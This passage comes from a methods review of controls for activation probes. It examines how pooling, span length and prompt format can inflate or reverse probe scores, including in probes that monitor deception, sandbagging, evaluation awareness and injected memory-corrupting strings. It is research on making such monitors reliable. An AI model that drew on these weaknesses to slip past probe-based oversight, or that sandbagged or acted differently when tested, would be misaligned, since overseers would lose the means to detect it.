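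The audit shows that deleting a suspected cue and deleting random text can have very different effects, but not how common the problem is in activation probes. The scores depend on wording, the controlled experiments mostly used one pair of models, and no deployed system relies on a score computed this way from 50 characters.

### Random excerpts in the agent-identity study

In *Identity as Attractor*, Vasilenko (2026) studied mean-pooled activations for a document that defines an AI agent's identity, including its priorities and how it uses memory. The activations for the document and its seven paraphrases lay closer to each other than to those for documents about other agents. He then tested whether the activations for an 88-word summary also lay near the center of this group, using 30 random excerpts of about 88 words from the document as a baseline.

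In both models tested, the summary was closer to the center than all 30 excerpts, which gives the smallest p-value this test can produce, 1/31 or about 0.03. Other results in the study make this comparison harder to interpret. The table gives cosine distances from the center for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Text | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 0.248 | 0.136 | 0.069 |
| Random excerpts, average | 0.583 | 0.523 | 0.359 |
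| Unrelated paper on protein folding | 0.366 | 0.333 | 0.347 |

The protein-folding paper was closer to the identity document than the document's own excerpts were on average, and the same was true at all three layers of Gemma 2 9B, the other model. The paper's length, 4,096 tokens after truncation, may be part of the reason, because averages over many tokens tend to have higher cosines with each other. Vasilenko argues instead that the length made it harder for the paper to come close. Length cannot be the whole explanation, since the summary was as short as the excerpts and much closer. Broken sentences or lost formatting may also have made the excerpts less similar to the full document.

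An earlier test used a single random excerpt, whose distance at layer 8 was 0.198, lower than the summary's. That was about 11 standard deviations below the average of the 30 later excerpts. Vasilenko calls the earlier excerpt unrepresentative, but the gap is too large for an unlucky draw from the same distribution. He probably selected or formatted that excerpt differently, which would make the result depend on the sampling rule.

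The excerpts had the same number of words as the summary but possibly a different number of tokens, because the document mixes Russian prose with English computer commands, which may split into tokens differently. Vasilenko also ran each excerpt as a separate input, so its tokens lacked their original context and every average included the first token of a new input. Pooling spans from the full document's activations would avoid both effects, but the resulting baseline would not be comparable to a separate summary.

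Pooling also affected the main result. With mean pooling, the paraphrases were clearly closer to each other than to the documents about other agents, but the last token's activation showed no significant difference at any tested length. Vasilenko attributes this to the last token mainly encoding what comes next. Length is unlikely to explain the main result, because he kept the documents within about 15% of the original's token count. But seven paraphrases of a financial analyst's document also formed a tight group, so most of the clustering would appear with any document and its paraphrases.

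## Which other controls detect a pooling confound, and which miss it?

Random spans and trigger-free data take effort to build, so many probing studies rely on simpler controls. A useful test case for these controls is a dataset in which the classes differ only in span length. The positive spans have 100 tokens, the negative spans have 20, and the tokens contain no signal. A probe that scores each span by its highest token score still reaches an AUROC of 0.83.

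| Control | What it tests | Does it reveal a pure length difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Whether the probe can fit arbitrary labels | No |
| Random directions | Whether the class difference dominates the activations | Only when the probe takes a maximum over token scores |
| Length-only classifier | Whether length predicts the class | Yes |
| Position-only or words-only classifier | Whether position or wording predicts the class | Only if these features reveal length |
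| Regressing out length | Whether separation remains without the linear effect of length | Partly |
| Matching on length | Whether separation remains at equal lengths | Yes |
| Placebo insertion | Whether harmless inserted text has the same effect | Yes, if the placebo is as long as the trigger |
| Excess over surface features | Whether activations separate the classes better than surface features do | Yes, if length is one of the features |
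| Steering | Whether the probe's direction affects the model's output | No |

### Random labels and control tasks

The simplest control is to shuffle the class labels, retrain the probe and check that the score falls to chance. If it doesn't, the probe may be memorizing examples, or information may be leaking from the test set.

Shuffling also breaks the link between class and length. In the example, each shuffled class gets about as many long spans as short ones, so the AUROC averages 0.5. With 100 spans per class, the real score of 0.83 is about eight standard deviations above the mean shuffled score, which looks like strong evidence even though the probe has detected only length.

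A researcher can correct a permutation test for span length by shuffling labels only among spans of similar length, which preserves the link between length and label. If no group of similar-length spans contains both classes, the shuffle leaves every label unchanged, and the test cannot produce a small p-value. This is the right outcome because such data cannot separate the effect of length from that of the property.

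John Hewitt and Percy Liang's control tasks use random labels differently. In the Stanford NLP Group's example, the real task is to predict each word's part of speech from 45 options. The control task assigns each word in the vocabulary one of these options at random and keeps it the same wherever the word appears. No language model can have learned these labels, so a probe can only succeed by recognizing words and memorizing their labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

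Selectivity can expose a misleading score. A small neural network predicted parts of speech with 97.0% accuracy from the second layer of ELMo, an early language model, and 97.1% accuracy from a baseline with random contextualization. But selectivity was 10.8 points higher for ELMo, so the baseline's score depended more on memorized words. Linear probes were considerably more selective than neural networks.

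High selectivity does not show whether a probe uses span length, because the control labels depend only on the word. A control task better suited to length would assign a random label to each span length, much as Mehrafarin and Konstas did with positions. A simpler test is to train a probe to tell short spans from long ones within a single class. If it succeeds, the pooled vectors encode length, and the main probe could have used it.

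### The reasoning-operations study

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* shows how much a random-label baseline can fail to rule out. The researchers sorted passages of mathematical reasoning into eight operations, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic, and trained probes to recognize these operations in three models. They represented each passage by its first, middle or last token, or by the mean of its tokens.

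The researchers' random baseline combined random labels with random token positions. Random labels alone reduce the expected score to chance, so adding random positions tests nothing further. A random-span baseline would instead keep the real labels. The researchers also ran 96 permutation tests, all with p < 0.001, but a length effect could have produced the same result.

The study does not match the operations on span length or report a length-only classifier. Passages of up to 50 tokens kept their full length, so one operation could have had systematically shorter spans than another. The researchers also rescaled every span vector to norm 1 before fitting the probe. If the vectors are averages, this rescaling can turn a difference in span length into a difference in direction.

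The middle-token results are the best evidence against a pooling explanation, since they involve no averaging. Without the supervised projection, the AUROC for Qwen3-8B was 0.873 with the middle token and 0.938 with the mean. Switching from the middle token to the mean raised it from 0.862 to 0.914 for the second model and from 0.793 to 0.872 for the third. Most of the separation therefore exists without pooling. The mean's extra 0.05 to 0.08 could come from less noise, length or both.

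Another control applied the mean-pooling method to passages from a Harry Potter novel, labeled by five functions, such as question or speculation. AUROC averaged 0.551 across layers, compared with 0.936 for reasoning operations with the same number of examples per label, so the method does not separate every set of labeled passages. But this is weak evidence against a length confound unless the five kinds of passage differ in length as much as the reasoning operations do.

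### Random directions

Another common control replaces the probe's weights with a random direction. For a linear score on a single vector, reversing the direction reverses the ranking, so an AUROC of A becomes 1 − A. Each direction is as likely to be drawn as its opposite, so the mean AUROC over random directions is 0.5 for any two classes, even perfectly separable ones, and only the spread around 0.5 is informative.

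Let δ be the difference between the class means and tr(S) the total variance within a class. If the variance spreads over many dimensions, a random direction one standard deviation above the average has an AUROC of about

Φ(|δ|/√(2tr(S))).

Suppose |δ|² is a hundredth of tr(S), and the variance is spread evenly over 1,000 coordinates. The formula gives 0.53 for a random direction, while the best linear probe reaches 0.99. So random directions can stay close to chance whether the best probe detects deception, topic or length. Averaging 100 independent tokens makes the variance 100 times smaller and raises the formula's result to 0.76. A study of pooled vectors therefore has to measure the spread on pooled vectors.

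The symmetry fails when the probe takes the maximum token score, because reversing the direction turns the highest score into the lowest. In the example with 100 and 20 tokens, every random direction has an expected AUROC of 0.83. Here, random directions are a cheap and effective test for length bias. (Taking the maximum of each coordinate first restores the symmetry, because the probe then scores a single vector.)

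In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used random directions to support a claim about six models. They computed a probe direction from 16 pairs of prompts, where each pair presented the same task once as a real user's request and once as a test. They then used the direction to distinguish 100 real user requests from 100 prompts in MASK, an honesty test. At the best layer, the AUROC exceeded 0.7 for every model.

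Random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer over ten seeds. Heidari and colleagues conclude that the separation is specific to evaluation awareness and not a general property of the activations. The mean cannot support this, because random directions would average 0.5 in any case. The narrow spread does show that an arbitrary direction would not have worked, but it doesn't show what the chosen direction detects. In Anthropic's sleeper-agent study, by contrast, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953.

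The researchers acknowledge that the two sets of test prompts differ in topic, style and length. They argue that the probe is unlikely to depend on these because the 16 pairs they built it from match in all three. This argument is better than the one based on random directions, but it concerns only how they built the probe. Differences in topic or length between the test sets can still shift activations along the probe's direction.

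The main result uses the last token, so it involves no pooling. For one model, Nemotron3-49B, probing the last token worked only in the earliest layers, and the researchers also averaged the probe's scores over the whole prompt. From the middle layers on, the AUROC was about 0.3, so the probe separated the prompts in the wrong direction. A threshold set on other benchmarks also gave below-chance accuracy. The researchers interpret this as real separation whose direction depends on the benchmark.

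Prompt length is another possible explanation, because every prompt contains the same formatting tokens, and they make up a smaller share of the average in longer prompts. If MASK prompts were longer than the user requests and the other benchmarks' prompts were shorter, the effect would have opposite signs on MASK and the other benchmarks. A classifier that uses only prompt length could test this, but comparing against random directions cannot.

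The study makes better use of random directions when it compares probe scores with how strongly the models' answers expressed awareness of being tested. It takes the absolute correlation, which does not average to zero, and uses the highest value across random seeds as the baseline. The real probe exceeded this baseline in only two of the six models, with correlations of 0.188 against 0.134 and 0.159 against 0.124.

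### Classifiers that see only length, position or words

A surface classifier predicts the class from simple features of the text instead of activations. If it does well from length alone, a probe might have used length too, though the probe may not be able to. In the example, a length-only classifier is always right, while a linear probe on raw averages of symmetric token scores stays at 0.5.

If a classifier given only span length predicts the labels no better than chance, length alone cannot explain the probe's score, provided the classifier is flexible enough to detect how length relates to the labels. A linear classifier could miss the pattern if, for instance, one class contains both the shortest and the longest spans.

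Classifiers based on other features can also detect length indirectly. A span's word counts add up to its length, so a linear classifier on raw word counts can use length. In the reasoning-operations study, the position-only classifier recorded which of 50 equal intervals of the text a passage touched, and longer passages touch more intervals. In a 1,000-token text, a 10-token passage touches one or two, and a 50-token passage touches three or four. For Qwen3-8B, the AUROC was 0.718 for this classifier, 0.849 for the better of two word-based classifiers, and 0.937 for the mean-pooled probe. These comparisons make a pure length effect less likely, but neither measures length separately.

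*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) gives a clearer example of how controls can disagree. Nabi tested whether a single direction in a small Qwen model separates reasoning problems from factual questions. In his first dataset, prompt length alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.994, so he rebuilt the dataset to reduce the difference in length.

| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe with random labels | 0.48 |
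| Length only | 0.66 |
| Words only | 0.991 |
| Activations, single direction | 1.00 |

The words alone nearly separate the classes, even though the random-label result looks reassuring. Nabi argues that the activations contain more information about the class than the words do, but both scores are so close to 1 that the difference is hard to interpret. Activations could also reflect word order and subject matter, which simple word statistics capture poorly. The direction already had an AUROC of about 0.992 at the first layer, where surface features are a plausible source. Nabi describes it as separating these two groups of tasks, not as a general direction for reasoning.

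### Regressing out length

A researcher can also predict each activation coordinate from span length with a linear regression, subtract the prediction and train the probe on what remains. This removes linear effects of length, but pooling often produces nonlinear ones.

When averages of short spans scatter more widely than averages of long spans around the same mean, length does not predict any coordinate. Regressing out length therefore removes almost nothing, and a nonlinear probe can still recover length from the norms.

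A token that appears once in every span shifts the span's average in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of tokens in the span. Suppose a dataset contains equally many spans of 5, 20 and 80 tokens. The shared token makes up 20%, 5% and 1.25% of their averages. A straight line fits these values poorly, so regressing on n leaves 80% of the difference between the 5-token and 20-token spans. Regressing on 1/n would remove all of it.

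Regression can also remove real signal. If a feature responds to the property and not to length, regressing out length shrinks the difference between its class means by a factor of 1 − r², where r is the correlation between length and the class label and the classes are equal in size. Suppose the feature has an AUROC of 0.92 and length has one of 0.994, as in Nabi's first dataset. If both are normally distributed within each class, the regression reduces the feature's AUROC to about 0.62. A low score after regression is therefore weak evidence that the original probe relied on length.

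The researcher can avoid much of this loss by estimating the effect of length within each class and subtracting only that, so that the difference between the classes does not influence the slope. The correction still assumes a linear effect, and the classes must overlap in length. Without that overlap, it extrapolates to lengths that one class does not contain.

### The cost of matching

Matching requires no assumption about the shape of the length effect. If every positive span has a negative counterpart of the same length, any difference due only to length disappears under every pooling rule. However, most spans may have no counterpart.

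Nabi first paired reasoning problems from MATH-500 with PopQA questions of nearly the same length, which left only 20 examples. If there were ten per class, the AUROC of a probe with no signal would have a standard deviation of 0.13, so an AUROC of 0.75 could be due to chance. A linear probe with 1,024 weights can also fit almost any labeling of 20 examples perfectly, so its training accuracy is meaningless.

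He then added two more datasets, for a total of 97,477 examples after removing duplicates. He matched the classes by length within ten-token ranges, which left 400 examples. Length alone still predicted the class with an AUROC of 0.66, possibly because the reasoning problems tended to be at the longer end of each range. Narrower ranges would reduce this difference but leave fewer examples.

Matching on length did little to remove differences in wording, as the words-only score of 0.991 shows. It can also make the sample less typical. If reasoning problems are usually long and factual questions are usually short, the matched examples will mainly be short problems and long questions, so a result for them may not hold for other examples.

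Nabi used the activation of the final prompt token, so his length difference was not a pooling confound. The same trade-off would apply to pooled spans, where the researcher should match both the document length and the number of tokens that enter the pool.

### Placebo insertion

When the trigger is an inserted string, the researcher can insert a harmless string at the same place in a copy of the text. This placebo tests whether the trigger's content matters or any insertion would have the same effect.

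In *CLASP*, Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026) used this design to detect strings that corrupt the memory of Mamba, a language model that processes text through a running memory instead of attention. They made three versions of 2,483 résumés: one with no insertions, one with up to two malicious strings at random places, and one with harmless strings at the same places. Training on all three kept the classifier from relying on the position or formatting of the insertions.

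Le Mercier and colleagues also used the placebo to interpret activations on a separate collection of research abstracts with the same kinds of insertions. With malicious strings, some coordinates were among the most active up to 12 percentage points more often than without insertions. With harmless strings, this happened less often than without insertions for the same coordinates in nearly all of Mamba's 64 layers. Insertion alone therefore does not explain the increase. The classifier could still have learned the wording of the 15 malicious strings, so they also tested it on groups of strings it had not seen in training. Its F1 score for detecting malicious résumés fell from 99.3% to 91.6%, which is still high.

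CLASP classifies tokens one at a time and flags a résumé if it flags any token. This amounts to taking a maximum, so longer résumés have more chances of a false alarm. Because all versions of a résumé have nearly the same length, this bias affects them about equally.

A study that pools the inserted string would need placebos with the same number of tokens as the triggers. CLASP's harmless strings have a similar structure to the malicious ones but can differ in length. For example, "System: Windows 10" is the counterpart of a longer fake spam warning. When the token counts match, comparing the trigger with the placebo removes the effect of length. Comparing the placebo with clean text then measures how much separation the insertion itself produces.

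### Excess over surface features

A probe may outperform a surface classifier for reasons other than the property being probed. Braun (2026) examined this problem in *Excess Separability*, for probes meant to detect whether a model saw benchmark questions during training. Such a probe compares suspect questions with questions the model has not seen, and the two sets may also differ in topic, style or length.

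In simulations without contamination, Braun found that testing the size of the excess produced false positives between 3% and 99% of the time, depending on the size of the control set. He therefore tests how the excess changes from layer to layer, which cancels any constant error. He also subtracts the pattern found in a placebo comparison that has a similar surface difference but no contamination.

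The effect of length on pooled spans can vary with depth. If every span contains one of the tokens with enormous activations in the middle layers, mean pooling could reveal span length mainly in those layers. A test that relies on surface differences having the same effect at every layer would misclassify this peak as contamination. The placebo comparison can correct for this, but only if its groups differ in length as much as the real ones do.

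The correction worked in simulations but was unreliable on real models. When Braun repeated it with different splits of the data, its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution. Including this uncertainty raised Braun's only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The reasoning-operations study reports AUROCs 0.041 to 0.097 higher than those of its best word-based classifiers. Braun's results are a reason to treat such gaps cautiously, since a better surface classifier or another feature could shrink them.

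### Interventions

All of these controls are correlational. In an intervention, researchers change the model's activations and measure the effect on its output. Heidari and colleagues used steering, which means adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations while the model writes. A second language model rated from 0 to 3 how strongly each answer expressed awareness of being tested. Steering toward the evaluation side raised the average rating by up to about 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B, the effects were irregular, and some settings produced empty answers.

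Unlike an AUROC, this is evidence that the direction can influence what the model writes, but it does not show what made the probe's score differ between the two sets of prompts. In the same study, the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention being tested.

Successful steering does not rule out a pooling confound. Suppose a direction controls deception, and a researcher scores each span by its highest token score along that direction. If the deceptive spans have 100 tokens and the honest ones have 20, the deceptive spans would tend to score higher even if none of the recorded activations contained any sign of deception. Steering would still work, because it does not depend on how the researcher selected the spans.

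Replacing the trigger to make trigger-free data is also an intervention, but it changes the input and tests the pooled score more directly. If the researcher pools the same token positions in both versions, neither span length nor position can explain a change in the score.

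## Which published probing results depended on pooling, length or format?

To show that a result depends on pooling, a researcher has to change the pooling and little else. Few published probing studies include such a comparison. Liu and Shu's correction of an earlier finding about online comments is the clearest case of a pure length effect, but that finding concerned similarities between texts, not a probe. Some probing results have held up under related tests. The overthinking probe, for example, kept its accuracy after controls for position. For other results, the evidence ranges from an experiment that varied the pooling rule to plausible but untested suspicions.

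### Deception probes and the last four tokens

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research built probes that separated honest from deceptive responses by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. In 2026, another researcher ran the text of Apollo's datasets through five smaller models (1 to 9 billion parameters), using a different pipeline that averaged activations over the whole response. On held-out examples from the training dataset, the mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. But probes trained on role-playing dialogues tended to rank deceptive responses below honest ones on a sandbagging dataset, where the deceptive responses are deliberately poor answers to multiple-choice questions. The AUROCs there were between 0.157 and 0.273.

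The averaging was one possible cause. The role-playing responses are free-form dialogue, while the sandbagging responses contain reasoning, formatting tags and a selected answer, so the two averages cover very different kinds of tokens. To test this, the researcher replaced each sandbagging response with a fixed sentence that gave only the selected answer, and averaged over either the whole response or its last four tokens. The researcher chose the four-token window using one model, fixed the analysis plan, and then ran the test on another model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with 912 responses.

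| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original response | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same edit raised the AUROC under one pooling rule and lowered it under the other. The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448.

In the table, the AUROCs from whole-response averaging and from the last four tokens differed by 0.356 for the original responses, but by only 0.043 for the fixed sentence. This is consistent with the earlier part of the response causing the difference, because the last four tokens make up a large share of the short fixed sentence. The ranking of the original responses was reversed only with whole-response averaging, but the AUROC of 0.577 from the last four tokens is also too low for a useful detector.

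The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of how the test responses were pooled, because the researcher trained a separate probe for each pooling rule, so the probe's direction changed along with the tokens it scored. Scoring each probe under both rules would separate these effects. It is also unclear whether the end of the response matters or just the smaller number of tokens. A comparison with four adjacent tokens from a random position could show which.

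Response length is one possible reason for the result. The pipeline subtracted the mean of the role-playing data from each pooled vector and then rescaled the vector to norm 1. Since the sandbagging data probably has a different mean, the rescaling could have turned differences in response length into differences in direction. The fixed sentence makes all responses about equally long but also removes the reasoning and the tags. Removing only the tags did not noticeably improve the whole-response AUROC in earlier tests, so the tags alone probably don't explain the result.

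The source of the questions could also matter. Most deceptive examples came from one question collection and most honest ones from another, so a score based only on the collection separated deceptive from honest examples with an AUROC of 0.946. The opposite changes also appeared within each collection, but one collection had only 21 deceptive examples and the other had only 29 honest ones.

The confirmation used one model, from the same family as the one the researcher used to choose the window. In an exploratory test on Gemma 2 9B, from another family, the fixed sentence barely changed the whole-response AUROC. The researcher later found that the code had mishandled the beginnings of some training responses, but fixing this reduced the difference only from 0.400 to 0.395.

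The follow-up shows that one pipeline's failure to transfer between datasets depended heavily on its pooling rule. These results do not refute Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who probed a much larger model that had written the responses itself, and who excluded the reasoning before the answer from their scoring. The same comparison would be worth running on the original probes.

### Evaluation awareness and line endings

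Noël mostly kept the pooling rule fixed and changed the text being pooled. He started from two published studies that disagree about whether larger models score higher on probes for evaluation awareness. Both studies used difference-of-means directions between prompts that announce a test and prompts that suggest ordinary use.

Noël paired each of six ways of announcing a test with each of six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and put the same tasks into all 36 combinations. For each combination, he measured the correlation between probe score and model size across four Qwen2.5 models. The correlation was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94. Changing only the way of suggesting ordinary use could move the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82. A researcher could therefore have obtained either published sign, depending on the wording they chose.

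Windows-style line endings also accidentally reversed the sign of a main result during the project. They had survived when the prompts were saved to a table file and reloaded, and they changed how the text was tokenized. Noël gives no figures for this error, so we can't tell whether it changed a large correlation or one close to zero. The line endings affected the activations of later tokens as well as the average, because later tokens could attend to them. The incident shows that the result was sensitive to the pooled text, but it doesn't show that mean pooling caused the reversal.

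Noël did vary the pooling rule for another result, that different wordings gave rather different directions. The mean cosine between these directions was 0.375 with mean pooling and 0.352 with the last token alone, so the difference was not caused by averaging over the many tokens that the wording contributes. Directions from the same wording and different tasks had cosines of 0.9995 with mean pooling and 0.984 with the last token.

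Noël also tested whether published scores were higher than those of a meaningless direction. The score in this literature is the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 across layers. To make a meaningless direction, he took the difference between the two prompts in each pair, reversed its sign at random, and averaged the results. This keeps the prompts, the pooling and the choice of the best layer, but removes the consistent contrast that gave the direction its meaning.

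Across eight combinations of model and prompt format, the meaningless directions averaged 70% to 116% of the published scores. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the published score was 0.211, while the floor set by the meaningless directions' average was 0.148 in one prompt format and 0.206 in another. The released code contains both formats but doesn't record which one produced the published score, so that score is either 2.07 or 0.18 standard deviations above the floor. Only 3 of Noël's own 11 results exceeded their floors by at least two standard deviations.

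The floor is high partly because the test and deployment prompts are easy to tell apart. A classifier that used only word counts had an AUROC of 0.993. Prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.595. That is 0.095 from chance, less than half the published 0.211, so ranking the prompts by length would not reproduce that score. For the refusal prompts, length alone reached 0.799, which makes a length-matched test more important there.

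One of the two published scaling results held up after Noël corrected for the choice of the best layer, which could have raised bigger models' scores more. When he subtracted an estimate of this gain, the correlation between score and size across 15 models fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. This correction would not remove an effect of prompt length or format. Noël also could not compare the scores with those from meaningless directions, because that would have required the original prompts and new runs of all 15 models.

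### Probes that detected a benchmark's format

Two other studies used the activation of a single token, so their results concern format and not pooling.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* trained a probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and casual user requests of similar length. It then used a language model to rewrite real user requests as benchmark-style questions, and the probe classified 94.5% of these as tests. The probe did not classify any of the conversational test prompts as tests. Rewriting user requests in a formal, academic tone without the benchmark layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the layout rather than to formal language.

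The probe missed every conversational test prompt, which is hard to explain if it detects testing in general. Its response to requests rewritten as questions with four answer options is easier to explain that way, because these no longer look like something a real user would send, and classifying them as tests might be correct.

Training the probe on all four kinds of prompt reduced its error on rewritten requests from 94.5% to 7.2% and raised its detection of conversational test prompts from 0% to 100%. The new probe may still not detect testing. All conversational test prompts came from one dialogue collection, MuTual, and all deployment prompts from another, ShareGPT, so the probe could have learned to recognize the collections. Held-out examples from the same collections would not reveal this. The researcher matched lengths only for the two groups in the usual comparison, and the MuTual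 prompts were shorter. A test on conversational test prompts from a new source would be more convincing. All these results come from one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

### The reasoning-mode probe

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, examined whether Qwen3-14B represents deduction, induction and abduction (inferring the best explanation) differently. They took 250 questions for each kind of reasoning, using a different benchmark for each. A linear probe on the last input token identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40.

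The researchers then used a regression to remove whatever in the activations they could predict from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

The drop is less informative than it looks because each kind of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so removing the source amounts to subtracting each class's own average activation. All three classes then have almost the same average, which leaves a linear probe almost nothing to learn, even if the model represents the three kinds of reasoning in completely different ways. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may remove real signal, and suggest removing only the number of options and the response length in future work.

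A probe for the source benchmark also reached 100% accuracy, but its labels were exactly the same ones under different names. The original accuracy is therefore not evidence that the model has separate reasoning modes, though the experiment cannot rule them out.

The other controls do not settle the question either:

- **Number of options.** A classifier that used only this number was right 33.3% of the time. This is puzzling, because only the abduction questions had two options. Recognizing those and always guessing the same class for the rest would give 66.7%.
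- **Four-option questions.** When the researchers compared only deduction and induction, which both had four options, the probe remained nearly perfect. It therefore didn't need the number of options to separate these two.
- **Written reasoning.** The researchers compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three modes, and the closest description was the intended one in 42.5% of cases. They treat this as barely above chance, but with 750 questions it would be about five standard errors above 33.3%. The model may adapt its reasoning slightly to the task.
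- **Steering.** Adding the difference between two modes to the activations corrected 40.0% of wrong answers, compared with 31.7% for random directions. The test used at most 15 questions, so its p-value of 0.286 cannot rule out a moderate effect.

Questions from a single benchmark that require different kinds of reasoning would remove the main problem.

Similar doubts arose about edge probing, an older family of tests in which a classifier predicts the grammatical role of marked spans. Probes on encoders with random weights could score about as well as probes on trained ones, which suggested that the scores depended heavily on the datasets and classifiers. Random encoders are also a useful control for pooling, because they remove everything the model learned in training but keep the spans' lengths and positions.

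### An untested case: counting

The two remaining studies report high scores from averaged activations at very early layers. Pooling could have contributed to these scores, as explained below, but no published test shows that it did.

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) proposes that language models miscount things mentioned in a prompt because they represent the correct count in a direction that the output layer does not read. In the main dataset, each passage mentions an animal 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 12 times. Garcia averaged the activations of all the mentions in each passage and trained a linear probe to predict the count. For Qwen3-8B, R² (the share of the variation in counts that the probe explains) was 0.977 at layer 0 and peaked at 0.997 at layer 3.

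The number of tokens averaged increases with the count, so it nearly determines the label. Even so, a linear probe on the average couldn't recover the count if all mentions had interchangeable activations. But if the first mention of a word has a different activation from the repeats, it shifts the average in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of mentions. A token that appears once in every span has the same effect. A linear probe can use this shift to predict the count, even if the model represents only whether the word has appeared before. The prediction improves if the second, third and fourth mentions also have distinct activations. For the six counts in Garcia's dataset, with the same number of tokens per mention and no noise, the best linear predictions give these values.

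| Mentions with distinct activations | R² for the count |
|---|---|
| First only | 0.61 |
| First two | 0.84 |
| First three | 0.92 |
| First four | 0.98 |

A probe could therefore recover the count almost perfectly from the average even if the model's activations did not distinguish the fifth mention from the twelfth, because much of the information about the count would come from the averaging.

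Garcia does not define layer 0, but it is probably the output of the model's first block. A separate probe on the last token of the prompt had an R² of 0.960 at layer 0. This would be impossible if layer 0 were the input embeddings and all prompts ended with the same instruction, because their last tokens would have identical embeddings. After the first block, mentions can already differ depending on the text before them, so their average could contain information about their number. The average of the input embeddings could not, if all mentions are written in the same way, because they would all have the same vector.

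The last-token probe is also the best evidence that Garcia's main conclusion does not depend on pooling. It uses one activation per prompt, and its R² was at least 0.99 from layer 2 onward. Forcing the model to choose the digit this probe predicted raised the model's accuracy from 13.7% to 98.7%. The claim about directions also held for the last token, where the cosine between the probe's direction and the output layer's digit directions was at most 0.014. If pooling inflated anything, it was probably the R² values for the averaged mentions.

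Garcia's other controls would not reveal such an effect. Shuffling the counts reduced R² from 0.990 to −0.042, but shuffling also breaks the link between the count and the number of averaged tokens. Another control used a random direction instead of the probe's to change the model's output, which does not test the averaging either.

A random-span baseline would average as many randomly chosen tokens as there are mentions. If R² were high, the number or position of the tokens would be enough to predict the count. A low R² would be less conclusive, because random tokens do not share the difference between a first mention and its repeats. Probing only the last mention in each passage would therefore help, because every average would contain a single mention. If R² remained near 0.98, the information would be in that mention's activation and not in the size of the pool.

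The first mention could serve as a negative control. Its activation cannot reflect later mentions, so a probe on it should fail to predict the number of mentions unless that number correlates with the earlier text, for example because the first mention tends to come sooner when there are more.

### An untested case: forbidden concepts

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) tested whether a concept remains detectable in a model's activations after the model is told not to mention it. The title refers to the finding that people who try not to think of a white bear may think of it more.

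They trained a probe for each of 17 concepts on sentences with and without the concept. They then applied the probes to prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment", either alone or with an instruction to avoid or include the concept. The table shows the mean probe scores in Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale from 0 to 1, at the layer where forbidding the concept had the largest effect.

| Tokens used | Layer | No mention of the concept | Concept forbidden | Concept requested |
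|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 1 | 0.160 | 0.792 | 0.761 |
| Average of the concept's tokens | 4 | 0.073 | 0.883 | 0.873 |
| Last token | 3 | 0.389 | 0.667 | 0.366 |

The instruction "Do not mention white bear" contains the words "white bear", and both averages include them. A high score may therefore mean only that the probe recognizes the concept's name.

The results at layer 0 support this explanation. The paper lists 33 layers for Llama, which has 32 blocks, so layer 0 is presumably the input embeddings. When Ramnauth and Scassellati averaged the concept's tokens there, the mean score was 0.802 whether the prompt forbade the concept or requested it. These scores should be identical because the same words have the same embeddings in both prompts. When the prompt didn't mention the concept, the score was 0.219, so a difference of 0.583 was present before the model had processed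 the instruction.

The average of all tokens peaked only one layer later, at layer 1. At that layer, the average may still mostly represent the words themselves, although tokens can already contain some context.

The researchers tried to avoid the problem by forbidding a description of the concept, such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", instead of naming it. The scores were still well above those of prompts without an instruction. But the descriptions contain closely related words, which a probe for the concept could also recognize. In Mistral-7B, these descriptions had their largest effect at layer 0. If layer 0 is again the input embeddings, the average there depends only on which tokens the prompt contains and how often each one appears.

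The pools also differ in size and selection. An instruction adds several tokens to a very short prompt, so the words that all prompts share make up a smaller part of the average. Prompts without the concept have no concept tokens to average, and the paper does not specify which tokens were used instead. If those tokens came from another part of the prompt, the selection rule differed between prompts with and without the concept.

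The last-token result involves no averaging, so pooling cannot explain it, but position might. In the researchers' example, the instruction that forbids the concept ends with "white bear", while the request reads "Include white bear in the description", so the last token is closer to the concept's name in the instruction that forbids it. A probe that responds to recently mentioned words would score the concept higher when it is forbidden, as happened here. The request scored slightly lower than prompts that did not mention the concept, which is hard to explain if the probe detects whether the concept is active in the model.

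The study already includes a useful control. Some prompts forbid an unrelated concept, as in "Do not mention flowers", which adds a similar instruction without naming the concept of interest. The paper gives no probe scores for these prompts, but it does compare the texts that the model wrote. Forbidding the concept of interest made the text 0.012 more similar to that concept than giving no instruction did. Forbidding an unrelated concept made the text more similar to the concept of interest by another 0.012. Selection may explain part of this, because the researchers excluded texts that named a forbidden concept. Even so, the small increase from forbidding a concept does not show that the concept leaks into the output.

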